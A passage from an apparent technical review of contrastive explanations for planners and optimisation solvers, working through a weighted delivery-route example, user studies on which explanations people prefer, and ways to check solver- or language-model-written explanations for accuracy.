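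If the program runs the full analysis overnight, it can answer questions immediately during the day. If there is no time for that, it can make the user's wish a hard constraint and look only for conflicts among the remaining goals. Eifler reports that the full analysis scales about as well as oversubscription planning, and that users who had the explanations identified trade-offs better than users who didn't.

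### Constraints that can't all hold

Many scheduling and routing systems use mixed-integer linear programs, in which the constraints and the objective are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, explain their solutions without computing an alternative at all. Their method, X-MILP, combines three things:

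1. the original constraints
2. the user's wish, written as a constraint
3. a requirement that the solution be at least as good as the one the solver returned.

If the wish makes the solution worse, nothing satisfies all three. The solver then extracts a minimal set of constraints that can't hold together, known as an irreducible infeasible subsystem. If something does satisfy all three, the user could have had her wish without making the solution worse, and the original solution was one of several equally good ones. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* describes the same technique for logic programs, where a question about why something is in a solution becomes a question about why an altered program has no solution.

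For the toll-free road, the combined problem requires a plan that avoids the toll and scores at least 17. One minimal conflict consists of those two requirements and the fact that no plan avoids the toll, keeps the break and arrives before noon. Without the break, a toll-free plan can score at most 14. With the break but without arriving before noon, it could score at most 15, even if it also had quiet roads and the electric van. Unlike Eifler's conflicts, this one depends on the weights, because they determine which preferences a plan must satisfy to reach 17.

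A second minimal conflict has quiet roads in place of noon. A toll-free plan with the break but without quiet roads could score at most 16. The solver returns whichever conflict it finds first, so the dispatcher may hear about noon but not quiet roads, which can also happen under the sufficiency standard. The electric van doesn't produce a third conflict, because a plan that satisfied everything else would score 18.

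Larger problems give longer conflicts. In one of Lera-Leri and colleagues' examples, a project has 30 activities and takes at least 43 time units, and a user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The answer is a network of short statements, for example that one activity must finish before another starts, or that certain activities leave a resource scarce at a certain time. Two statements are linked if their constraints share a variable. The researchers prove that the network is always connected. If it split into separate pieces, each piece could be satisfied on its own, because removing anything from a minimal conflict resolves it. The pieces would share no variables, so they could all be satisfied together, and there would be no conflict.

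How long an explanation takes depends heavily on the type of problem. Across 1,440 project schedules, the median time was 3.3 seconds to produce an explanation and 31.2 seconds to produce a schedule, and more than three quarters of the explanations took under a minute. In auctions where people bid for bundles of goods, explanations took a fraction of a second for small cases but averaged 550 seconds for one kind of medium-sized auction, about 20 times as long as finding the winning bids. Avoiding a second optimisation doesn't always save time, because showing why nothing better exists can be harder than finding the best solution.

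Smaller conflicts should be easier to read, so the researchers also tried an algorithm that guarantees the smallest one. About 70% of the time, the conflict it found was no smaller than the commercial solver's, and the algorithm took on average 40,000 times as long.

Lera-Leri and colleagues deliberately leave out how much worse the plan would be if it followed the user's wish, arguing that people prefer reasons to numbers. A dispatcher deciding whether to overrule the planner needs both. If she learns that no toll-free plan can reach 17 but not that the best one reaches 14, she can't tell whether avoiding the toll would make the plan slightly worse or much worse. The researchers measured computing times and conflict sizes but did not involve users.

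### The smallest change of weights

A dispatcher may care less about why the planner didn't choose B than about what would have to change for it to do so. *Inverse optimisation* starts from a solution and looks for an objective that would make it the best one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method of explanation. Someone specifies which solutions the user would like and which numbers in the problem may change, and the program finds the smallest change that makes one of those solutions optimal.

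They distinguish two versions of the result. After a *weak* counterfactual change, at least one optimal solution is among those the user wants. After a *strong* one, all of them are. The difference matters when solutions tie. Suppose only the weight for avoiding the toll can change, and call it t. The scores are then:

A = 17, B = 6 + t, C = 11 + t

At t = 6, A and C tie at 17, and the planner may return either. Above 6, C alone is best. The weak answer is 6, and the strong answer is the next value the firm allows, which is 7 if weights are whole numbers. Engelhardt and colleagues restrict the numbers to discrete values partly because there is no smallest fraction above 6.

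No value of t makes B the choice. B overtakes A once t passes 11, but C scores 5 points more than B whatever the toll weighs. To get B, the weight of the break has to change too. If it is b, the scores are:

A = 11 + b, B = t + b, C = 11 + t

B beats A if t is above 11, and it beats C if b is above 11, so both weights have to exceed 11 for B to win. If the dispatcher wants B, telling her only to care more about the toll is bad advice, because she would get C and her driver would lose the break.

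The program gets to this result by collecting rivals one at a time. If only those two weights can change, it goes through these steps:

1. With no rivals recorded, it leaves the weights as they are and proposes B. Solving the problem shows that A is better, so it records A.
2. The smallest change that brings B level with A raises the toll to 11. Solving again shows that C now scores 22 and B only 17, so it records C.
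3. The smallest change that brings B level with both rivals raises the break to 11 as well. All three plans now score 22, nothing beats B, and the search ends.

This is the weak answer. With whole-number weights, both must be 12 for B to win outright. Each round solves two optimisation problems, one to choose the weights and one to look for a better plan. The delivery problem takes three rounds, but a problem with millions of feasible plans may take many more.

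The answer also depends on which weights may change. Raising the toll and the break to 12 adds 15 points in total. If all five weights can change, B wins once the toll and the break each outweigh noon, quiet roads and the electric van combined. In whole numbers, the smallest change that achieves this totals 9 points. One way is to delete noon and quiet roads, as in the joint-removal answer. Another is to raise the toll to 6, cut noon to 0 and cut quiet roads to 3. This measure treats a point taken off noon the same as a point added to the toll, but a customer who was promised a morning delivery wouldn't consider them equivalent. Whoever sets up the explanation has to decide which weights can change and how much a change in each one matters.

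For some foils, such as the middle one of the three robot routes discussed earlier, no change of weights would make the planner choose them. A program that looks for the smallest change should report this, because otherwise the user may keep adjusting the weights without success.

Engelhardt and colleagues also allow changes to the constraints, which makes the problem much harder. They prove that, even if only one constraint can change, deciding whether a suitable change exists belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than integer programming. In their experiments on changing constraints, finding the best explanation took up to a few hours for problems with only 40 items. The experiments did not measure how long it takes to find a change of weights.

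### Five answers about the toll

Suppose the dispatcher asks each system why the van doesn't take a toll-free road.

| Method | Answer for the delivery | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving standard | The break | One run for each preference that A satisfies |
| Krarup and colleagues | The gap closes if the break's weight falls to 3 | Two runs for each combination of abstractions |
| Eifler | Avoiding the toll means losing the break, or losing noon, quiet roads and the electric van | Up to one test for each set of preferences |
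| Lera-Leri and colleagues | No plan avoids the toll, keeps the break and arrives before noon, so none can reach 17 | One search for a minimal conflict |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | The planner would choose C if the toll weighed more than 6 | Two runs per round |

All five answers are true, and all mention the break or involve its weight, but only Eifler's covers what B would give up. It is the best answer for a dispatcher who doesn't yet know what she would trade for a toll-free road. If she already has C in mind and wants to know how far the firm's weights are from hers, the threshold of 6 is more useful, and finding it takes little computation when only one weight can change. The re-solving standard is the easiest to add to an existing planner, although on a hard problem even a few extra runs may take too long.

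### When the reason is a fact about the world

Deleting preferences or changing their weights alters the plans' scores but never the list of feasible plans, so these tests can find only reasons in the objective. Suppose no plan can satisfy all five delivery preferences because the toll-free road has nowhere to park a van. If the council built a lay-by there and this made such a plan feasible, the plan would score 20, and the planner would choose it without any change to the weights. The dispatcher needs a parking place, but under the re-solving standard the break would still count as the reason, and she might argue with the firm about how much a driver's rest is worth.

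The two trucks are a similar case, where the objective is journey time and nobody disputes that shorter is better. The planner rejects the user's truck because meat spoils in 22 minutes and the truck has no refrigeration. If the firm stopped caring about time, the two trucks would rank equally, but the user would learn nothing about the meat.

Eifler handles such cases with a follow-up question. In her running example, a rover on Mars has 8 units of energy, which isn't enough both to photograph an icy area and to collect a rock sample. When a user asks why the two tasks conflict, the program finds the smallest relaxation of the rover's limits that removes the conflict, which here is one more unit of energy. The rover can then do both tasks if it skips certain others. The scientists can consider charging the battery for longer before they debate which task matters more.

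Engelhardt and colleagues' smallest example also depends on a constraint. One can read it as a firm's choice among three vans that cost 1, 2 and 2 to run and carry 1, 3 and 2 tonnes. The firm has 3 tonnes to deliver, and sending the second van alone is cheapest. If the third van could carry 3 tonnes, it would tie with the second. If the second van could carry only 2 tonnes, the firm would need two vans, and the first could go with either of the others at the same cost. Either change makes the third van part of a best solution, and both together make sending it alone the only best solution. The firm's preferences stay the same throughout, so the explanation is entirely about what the vans can carry.

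A minimal conflict will often consist mostly of such facts, but removing one of them may not be enough. Suppose the firm found a way to combine the toll-free road and the break with arrival before noon, but not with quiet roads or the electric van. The new plan would score 14, and A would still score higher. If the firm instead found a way to combine them with quiet roads alone, the plan would score 13. A toll-free plan would reach 18 and beat A only if the firm resolved both conflicts. A single minimal conflict proves that the dispatcher can't have her wish as things stand, but it doesn't identify everything she would have to change.

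The methods also differ in how they decide which facts can be changed. Krarup and colleagues' search can remove almost any detail of the model, which is how it reached a version of the problem where goods don't have to be in a truck. Eifler relaxes limits such as energy and time windows, and Engelhardt and colleagues leave the choice to whoever sets up the problem. A delivery firm would benefit from a short list of what it can change, such as loading times, shift hours and places to park. The system could then relax each item with the weights unchanged. If one of these changes produces a plan the dispatcher wants, she can raise it with whoever runs the depot or the rota. She should also check that the model is right, since the lay-by may already exist but be missing from the firm's map.

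## What listeners treat as relevant

The relevance standards lead to different explanations for the same van, all of them true. Arithmetic can't determine which one the dispatcher should hear, because that depends on what people look for in an explanation and what they can do with it. Several experiments address this question, but most measure whether people like an explanation, and few test whether it helps them understand the choice.

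### How people explain a worse plan

For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (ICAPS 2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning tasks, described in plain English and pictures. One was a version of the two-truck delivery of meat and cereals. In the others, a satellite took images, builders gathered materials for two houses, and a rover collected rock and soil data. Participants saw the best plan for each task, then explained why each of two extra constraints, considered separately, made the plan slower or the task impossible. This produced 160 explanations.

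Two coders independently noted the reasons in each explanation and matched them to details of the problem, such as an action's duration or a condition for taking it. The researchers then removed each detail from a formal version of the problem and measured whether the gap between the plans closed (convergence) and whether the original plan's cost changed (perturbation). They also traced each phrase to a likely source. Finally, the coders classified each explanation as causal or descriptive. For example, "Instrument 1 can take only one type of image" would give a cause of a delay, whereas "there are more steps" would only describe it. The coders agreed on 89% of these classifications and settled the rest by discussion.

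| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People cite details that the researchers can remove from the problem | 151 of 160 explanations |
| Removing the detail closes the whole gap | 159 of 265 details |
| If it does, the original plan's cost stays the same | 127 of 159 details |
| An explanation cites only one detail | 71 of 151 explanations (p = 0.26) |
| The content comes from the task, the question, the plans and reasoning about them | 88.3% of the text |
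| Explanations are causal and not just descriptive | 123 of 160 explanations |

The researchers tested every result except the fifth against a benchmark of one half, and only the single-detail hypothesis failed. The benchmark is arbitrary, because nobody knows how often a detail picked at random would close the gap. They also treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. Krarup and colleagues present the study as exploratory and leave confirmation to later work.

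The failed hypothesis matters most for choosing a standard. In 80 of the 151 explanations, people cited two or more details. For the slower truck, 16 explanations mentioned the longer drive, 12 the lack of refrigeration and 11 the spoiling meat, and removing any one of these would close the gap. This is some evidence against stopping at one sufficient reason, although Krarup and colleagues still recommend minimal explanations. But the three details are causally linked. The truck has no refrigeration, so the meat would spoil, so the driver has to take the longer route. Noon and quiet roads are separate reasons for plan A, and people might be more willing to leave one of them out.

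People also cited details that made no difference, which accounted for 48 of the 265 details. When the satellite had to use a second instrument, explanations included 21 mentions of the time needed to turn an instrument on, calibrate it or turn it off, but the satellite could do all of this alongside other actions. A system that copied human explanations would repeat these mistakes.

All eight questions were about why a plan took longer or why a task became impossible. Participants never had to weigh one preference against another, so the study can't show whether they would have mentioned the toll.

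### What contrast saves, and whether people want it

In Winikoff's tests on random goal trees, naming a foil kept explanations short even when the full version was long. To find out whether people wanted the shorter version, Winikoff ran a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

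Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail, but those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more. Their median trust scores on a five-point scale were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone.

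The evidence on understanding is weaker. People who read contrastive explanations rated their own understanding higher in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). If the six tests were independent, at least one such result would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust. Higher trust was a good result in this survey because the systems were trustworthy. The survey doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would also help people distrust a system that had chosen badly.

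### Adding reasons and leaving out steps

A contrastive explanation gives a reason and leaves things out, and people may like one of these features without liking the other. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) tested the two separately by showing 100 people a robot's routes across three grid maps. Some explanations only stated a move, while others added that it led to the shortest route or kept the most options open. For whole routes, one version listed every move and another listed only the moves at "critical" squares, adding that all other decisions led to equivalent routes.

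A square is critical if the robot's best and worst moves there differ by more than a set threshold. On the researchers' sample map, the robot can expect to travel another 5.667 squares if it goes east from square 10, and 9.667 if it goes south. The difference of 4 exceeds the threshold of 0, so the explanation includes that move.

People preferred the added reasons to the bare move, by 46% to 38% for the shortest-route reason and 48% to 32% for the flexibility reason. They disliked the omissions, with only 26.3% preferring the list of critical moves and 57.7% preferring the complete list. They also rated their understanding lower with the shorter list, although they spent less time on it.

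Chen and colleagues also tried a version that combined both reasons with the shorter list. They write in their discussion that it did not raise self-rated understanding, although they had expected it to, but in their summary of the same results they write that contrastive explanations did. The study is therefore poor evidence about the combination.

The moves that people missed did not affect the length of the route. Similarly, when the foil is B, the driver's break does not help explain the choice, because both plans keep it. A dispatcher may still want to hear that the driver gets a break, and saying "both plans keep the break" adds only a few words. The comparison is loose, since someone following a route on a map may want every move just to see where the robot goes.

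### Contrast without the difference in length

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) independently varied whether explanations were contrastive and how long they were. The explanations were decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions, showing how a player called Bob moves through a maze. Every path in a complete tree ended in a move, whereas some paths in a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice", referring to another player whose rule the participants had memorised. Alice moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something blocks her.

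Participants used eight trees to predict Bob's moves, one complete and one contrastive for each combination of sizes. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, which left 51 who were probably better than average at this kind of task.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster predictions | Rated easier |
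|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Contrast never helped significantly, even when it halved the size of the tree. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took effort, although 98% of participants could recall it when asked. A dispatcher who asks about her usual route already knows it well, so the comparison may take her less effort. The trees showed what Bob does but not why, so the experiment tests contrast as a format, not which reasons to include.

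Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, also found no general preference for contrastive explanations. They analysed responses from 698 people, who each read about one automated decision, such as a loan refusal, a diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for being understandable, useful, trustworthy and sufficiently detailed. They found it harder to pick out what mattered in it, but still felt it helped them most to understand the decision.

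The loan refusal was an exception, where people preferred to hear what would have got the loan approved, or how they differed from a successful applicant. They may have wanted to know what to change, which a complete list of causes doesn't make obvious. However, the ranking doesn't show whether people preferred these explanations because they were contrastive or because they were shorter, since the complete explanation gave every cause and the contrastive ones gave only a few.

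### Reasons the listener can act on

When several causes are equally true, speakers tend to name the one that will be most useful to the listener. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 590 people in a game about two switches. In one version, a team scores only if both switches come on. The blue switch comes on 80% of the time and the orange one 20%. After a round in which both came on, a teammate who doesn't know the odds asks why the team scored. That teammate can turn on one switch in the next round.

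If a player turns on the orange switch, her team will score whenever the blue one comes on, which is 80% of the time. Turning on the blue switch instead gives the team only a 20% chance. Hearing that the team scored "because the orange switch came on" therefore leads her to the better move, although both switches caused the score.

The researchers modelled the speaker's choice as a trade-off between relevance and accuracy:

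P(answer) ∝ exp(β[λR + (1 − λ)T])

R is the reward the teammate can expect if she acts on the answer. T is 1 if the speaker replies that both explanations are equally good, and 0 if the speaker names one switch. λ sets how much relevance counts, and β sets how reliably speakers choose the best answer. The researchers estimated λ at 0.84. For the game above, the model predicts that 53% of speakers will name the orange switch, 9% will name the blue one, and 38% will say both explanations are equally good.

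Kirfel and colleagues tested twelve versions of the game, varying whether the team won or lost points, whether it needed one switch or both, and how much control it had over them. The combined model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for relevance alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone, though the combined model has some advantage because it has one more fitted parameter. People also said that both answers were equally good more often than they were indifferent about which switch to control themselves, which suggests that they cared about accuracy as well as usefulness.

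In the delivery example, both the driver's break and the toll explain why A beats C, but which one is worth mentioning depends partly on what the dispatcher can change. If she can reschedule the driver, the explanation should mention the break, because C would win without that preference. If she controls the toll budget, it is more useful to tell her that C would win if avoiding the toll had a weight above 6. Speakers in the game knew exactly what their teammate wanted and could do, but a planning system would have to ask. The experiment also recorded only what speakers chose to tell their teammate, so it doesn't show how well a listener would act on it.

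### What the listener doesn't already know

A reason is less useful to someone who already knows it. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) treat explanation as *model reconciliation*, which Krarup and colleagues describe as showing how the planner's model of the problem differs from the person's. The explanation can leave out whatever the two models share.

The preference worth mentioning then depends on what the dispatcher believes. Here are three mistakes she might make about the firm's weights, with the smallest correction that makes A the best plan by her own reckoning:

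| What she believes | Plan she expects | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| The toll and the break each weigh 12 | B, by 24 to 23 | The toll weighs 3 |
| Noon and quiet roads don't count | B, by 9 to 8 | Noon weighs 5, or quiet roads weigh 4 |
| The break doesn't count | C, by 14 to 11 | The break weighs 6 |

If she thinks the toll and the break each weigh 12, she needs to hear about the toll, which favours B. An explanation that followed either the support or the joint-removal standard would leave out the toll and mention noon and quiet roads, whose weights she already knows. The correction is short because it covers only what she needs for this decision. She will still think that the break weighs 12, which may mislead her when a later plan omits the break.

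This approach requires the system to estimate what the dispatcher believes, which it could do by asking her which plan she expected and why. It also assumes that the planner's weights are correct. If the firm has given the toll too little weight, the dispatcher's belief may be closer to the truth than the system's correction.

### Learning which explanations a user prefers

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) presents MACHOP, a method that lets users show by their choices what they want from an explanation. It explains moves in puzzles such as Sudoku by listing the filled squares and rules that force a number into a square. The smallest explanation isn't always the clearest. In the paper's example, one explanation uses four filled squares and three rules, and another uses eight filled squares and one rule. The researchers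 consider the second, larger explanation easier to follow.

MACHOP gives each explanation e a cost, which is a weighted sum of features φ(e) such as the number of rules. It shows the user two explanations and adjusts the weights w after each choice:

new w = w + η(φ(rejected) − φ(chosen))

The learning rate η controls how much each choice changes the weights. In the delivery example, suppose the features are the number of preferences mentioned and the number of A's drawbacks left out, and both weights start at 1. "A arrives before noon" mentions one preference and leaves out one drawback, so its penalty is 2. "A arrives before noon and keeps to quiet roads but incurs the toll" mentions three and leaves out none, so its penalty is 3. If the dispatcher chooses the longer explanation and η is 0.25, the weights become 0.5 and 1.25. The longer explanation's penalty is now 1.5 and the shorter one's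 is 1.75, so the system would choose the longer one next time.

MACHOP avoids questions with obvious answers by requiring the second explanation to be better than the first on at least one feature. It also concentrates on features that have mattered to the user so far or that it has rarely compared.

Thirty people tried MACHOP on Sudoku. After ten choices, they still preferred the smallest explanation to the one MACHOP had learned, by 52.2% to 25.2%. After 30 choices, they preferred the learned one 70.7% of the time, and 20 more choices made little difference. The study took each person 45 to 90 minutes, but a delivery firm could collect 30 choices over several weeks of ordinary use.

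Foschini and colleagues measured only which explanations people preferred. If a system learned from such preferences, a dispatcher tired of hearing about the toll could train it to stop mentioning the toll, and would then be more satisfied but less well informed.

### Liking an explanation and understanding the choice

| Study | People | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Krarup and colleagues | 20 | What people write when they explain |
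| Winikoff | 104 | Preference, trust, self-rated understanding |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | Preference, trust, self-rated understanding, time spent |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 51 | Speed and accuracy of predictions, perceived difficulty |
| Ahn and colleagues | 698 | Rankings, including perceived understanding |
| Kirfel and colleagues | 590 | Which cause speakers choose to mention |
| Foschini and colleagues | 30 | Preference |

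Only Narayanan and colleagues checked readers' understanding against correct answers. The earlier studies of rescue robots and exercise choices also tested performance, but they compared whole systems or different foils rather than rules for choosing preferences.

A simple experiment could test the standards directly. Each participant would read one standard's explanation of why the planner chose A over B, then say which plan it would choose if the firm dropped the noon preference. The planner would still choose A, but a participant whose explanation mentioned only the noon preference might well answer B. That participant could be satisfied with the explanation despite having misunderstood the choice.

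### Matching the standard to the user

Until somebody runs such a test, the best guide is what the user wants to do with the answer. If a dispatcher wants a short answer, the sufficiency standard is a good start, but the explanation should also mention the toll, because people dislike omissions: "A arrives before noon, which counts for more than avoiding the toll." That dislike is also a reason to give her the remaining preferences if she asks.

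A dispatcher who wants to change the plan needs to know which preferences to drop together, and that answer should be checked by solving the whole problem again. To get plan B, she would have to drop both the noon and quiet-road preferences. If she can't drop both, the system should ask whether another toll-free plan would do. Plan C might suit her, in which case the preference to discuss is the one about the break.

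Someone auditing the objective needs the difference standard, with the weights shown, because a shorter answer may omit a preference whose weight is wrong. The auditor should also see the preferences on which the plans agree, such as the driver's break, because the firm may have weighted one of those wrongly too.

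## Putting the explanation into words and checking that it is true

Once a system has chosen which preferences to mention, it has to put them into sentences. It can fill in a template, assemble a narrative from stored facts, or have a language model write the text. The less a method restricts the wording, the more its output needs checking.

### Filling in a template

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps. The delivery firm would write two phrases for each preference, one for plans that satisfy it and one for plans that don't, and a program would insert the right ones. Under the support standard, the answer to "why A rather than B?" could read:

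> The planner chose A over B because A arrives before noon, keeps to quiet roads and uses the electric van. B does none of these.

Under the difference standard, with weights, it could read:

> A arrives before noon (5 points), keeps to quiet roads (4) and uses the electric van (2), and B does none of these. B avoids the toll (3), which A has to pay. The planner chose A because A's advantages total 11 points and B's total 3.

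Both answers are true, but the dispatcher needs the second to learn that the van will incur the toll. If she gets the first, she may not find out until the bill arrives.

Five preferences need only ten phrases, so someone can proofread them all before the planner runs. Any later mistake must come from the data or from the program that selects the phrases. Templates can still leave out useful detail. "B does not arrive before noon" is true whether the van arrives at five past twelve or at six in the evening. Both arrivals score the same under the objective, but the dispatcher would care about the difference, so the template should include the planned arrival time.

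Templates also need maintenance. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* points out that designers who hard-code which qualities to compare must revise the code whenever someone adds a new one.

### Building a narrative from stored facts

That paper's own method, ACXON, stores information about a robot's plans as short facts and builds sentences from the facts it finds. In its example, someone asks a robot for a drink, and the robot has one plan for fetching tea and another for fetching cola. The tea plan has six tasks and a cost of 27, and the cola plan has eight tasks and a cost of 59. Logical rules compare these figures and add new facts, for instance that the tea plan has a lower cost.

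ACXON can collect facts at three levels of detail. The first covers direct relations between the two plans, the second adds their tasks and qualities, and the third adds details of those tasks and qualities, such as the actual costs. The program deletes facts that are the same for both plans and joins the rest with words like "while" and "which". The narrative for the drinks begins: "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'."

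The narrative can include a new quality without anyone writing a template for it, but the English is clumsy and the text can be very long. From word counts for 30 pairs of plans, the researchers estimated that a robot would take an average of 9 seconds to speak the first level, 101 seconds for the second and over four minutes for the third. Comparing only the plans' qualities helps by reducing the number of facts retrieved, from 15 to 7 for the drinks. The researchers haven't yet tested the narratives on users.

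A more serious problem for the dispatcher is that, under ACXON's rules, a plan is better only if it is better on every quality. B avoids the toll and A doesn't, so the narrative would list their differences without indicating which plan is better. The same would happen with any Pareto-optimal foil. Users can substitute their own rule, and a firm with a weighted objective should.

### Letting a language model write the text

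A language model can produce more natural prose, but it may also invent reasons. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, therefore leave the reasoning to a solver. They extend X-MILP, their earlier method of finding conflicts among constraints. The work divides as follows:

1. A program turns the user's question into a constraint, using a list of question types that an expert has prepared.
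2. The solver looks for a minimal conflict between that constraint, the original constraints and the requirement to do at least as well as the chosen solution.
3. A program labels each constraint in the conflict with a template, such as "Subject u is compulsory", and links constraints that share a variable.
4. The language model GPT-4o receives the problem description, the solution, the question, the labelled reasons and their links, and writes a short paragraph.

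The solver finds the reasons, and the language model only puts them into words. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for planning. A formal explanation system produces the reasons, and a language model translates them for the user.

The main example from Lera-Leri and colleagues is a six-semester degree plan that puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. A student asks why it isn't in semester 4. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, so she must take it by semester 5. It requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming, which run only in spring, so she must take one of them by semester 4. Both require Programming Fundamentals first, so semester 4 is too late for it. Because this foil is infeasible, the example doesn't show how well the model explains a trade-off between preferences.

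Semester 3 would have been just as good as semester 2. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the data and the solution without any analysis from the solver, it wrongly answered that semester 3 would break the prerequisites. The question implied that something must be wrong with the alternative, and GPT-4o's answer relied on that assumption. The full method reports that the two plans are equally good because the solver finds no conflict.

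The evaluation doesn't measure how often the solver prevents such mistakes, because both versions tested received the solver's reasons. Only one also received the links between those reasons.

| Average result | Degree plans, with links | Degree plans, without | Project schedules, with links | Project schedules, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
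| Years of education needed to read it | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The links made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, because the model mentioned nearly all of them anyway, but they helped considerably when there were more. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which scores language models' explanations of denied requests against an exact set of rules, also found that the explanations got worse when there were four or more reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues used GPT-4o because it led a public ranking in March 2025, and newer models may leave out fewer reasons.

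An average of 84% means that some paragraphs omit constraints. Every constraint in a minimal conflict is necessary, so those paragraphs do not prove their conclusions. The percentage also doesn't measure whether the model described each reason correctly. Lera-Leri and colleagues claim fewer errors but give no error rate, and they leave a user study to future work.

The researchers' own example contains an error, although they describe GPT-4o's text as complete and free of mistakes. The text implies that the student needs both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming before Operating Systems Programming, when she needs only one of them. The recommended plan leaves out Object Oriented Programming, so a student who believed the text might think her plan was invalid.

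### Checking the explanation

A firm can catch most such mistakes by testing each claim separately. For the choice of A over B, the tests and their results are:

| What to check | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Add the weights of the preferences each plan satisfies | A scores 17, B scores 9 |
| Foil | Test B against the original hard constraints | B is feasible |
| Optimality | Compare A's score with the highest score the solver can't rule out | Both are 17, so there is no gap |
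| Ties | Look for a different plan that scores at least 17 | None exists |
| Cited preferences | Delete them and solve again | B wins by 9 to 6 |
| Wording | Compare every statement with the figures above | The second template passes |

The program that recomputes the scores should work out from the route whether the van arrives before noon. If it copies the planner's answer, it will also copy any mistake in it.

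If the user has named only a property, a failed search for a foil may not prove that no plan has that property. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a moving car. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists for such a system. Sarwar therefore adds an analysis that tries to prove there is no plan within a set bound.

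The solver's conflict can't replace the feasibility test either, because it can include the score requirement even when the user's alternative is infeasible. Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that such a conflict means the alternative is feasible but worse. Suppose the dispatcher asks for a plan that avoids the toll, keeps the break and arrives before noon, which is impossible. The solver might instead return the conflict that prevents any toll-free plan from scoring 17, which is that none can combine the break with quiet roads. That conflict includes the score requirement, so the program would wrongly report a feasible plan with a lower score.

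If the solver stops early, the explanation should give the remaining gap. Suppose the solver has found A, which scores 17, and proved that no plan can score more than 18. The text should describe A as the best plan found, at most 1 point below the best possible. The comparison with B still holds, because A scores more than B whether or not a better plan exists. If the solver can prove that every other plan scores less than 17, then A is optimal and no other plan ties with it.

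The deletion test has to match the claim. The support answer credits three preferences together, and deleting all three leaves A with 6 points, B with 9 and C with 3, so B wins, as it should. Saying only that A arrives before noon is wrong if it means that A needed the early arrival to win, because A stays ahead when that preference is deleted. If it means that the early arrival was enough, the right test is to delete quiet roads and the electric van instead. A then beats B by 11 to 9, so the claim holds. The toll counts against A, so deleting it should increase A's lead, and it does, from 8 points to 11.

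Deletion can also test whether a reader has understood an explanation, as in the experiment suggested earlier for comparing the standards. In *xInv* (2025), language models read one about how a program had planned a path around 12 obstacles, then predicted which obstacle's removal would improve the path most. The researchers found the right answer by removing each obstacle in turn and rerunning the program. All the models did better than chance.

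Checking the wording takes more care with a language model than with templates, because the sentences are new each time. A program can confirm that every number is correct and every selected preference appears, but it may misread which plan a sentence favours. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used text-matching rules to read models' choices and found that one rule returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that could be judged. This mistake is easy to make with contrastive sentences because they name both options. A person should therefore compare a sample of the explanations with the solver's figures, paying attention to small words such as "or" and "and". The system can also print the figures beside the text so that the dispatcher can check them herself.

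### When nobody has written down the objective

These checks depend on a written objective and constraints, but the planner doesn't have to choose from a short list of named actions. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that earlier contrastive methods don't transfer to planners that deal with continuous, uncertain movement. However, Sarwar's work covers continuous change. A planner that estimates its scores by sampling can also be checked by sampling again, although the result will be a range.

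Suppose instead that the dispatcher describes her wishes to a language model and asks it to plan the route. The model returns A with the explanation, "I chose A over B because it arrives before noon." The planner's template could produce almost the same sentence. But the language model has no stated weights to add up, so nobody can calculate A's lead or prove that A was its best option. If the dispatcher asks for weights, the model can supply some, but nothing guarantees that it used them to choose A.

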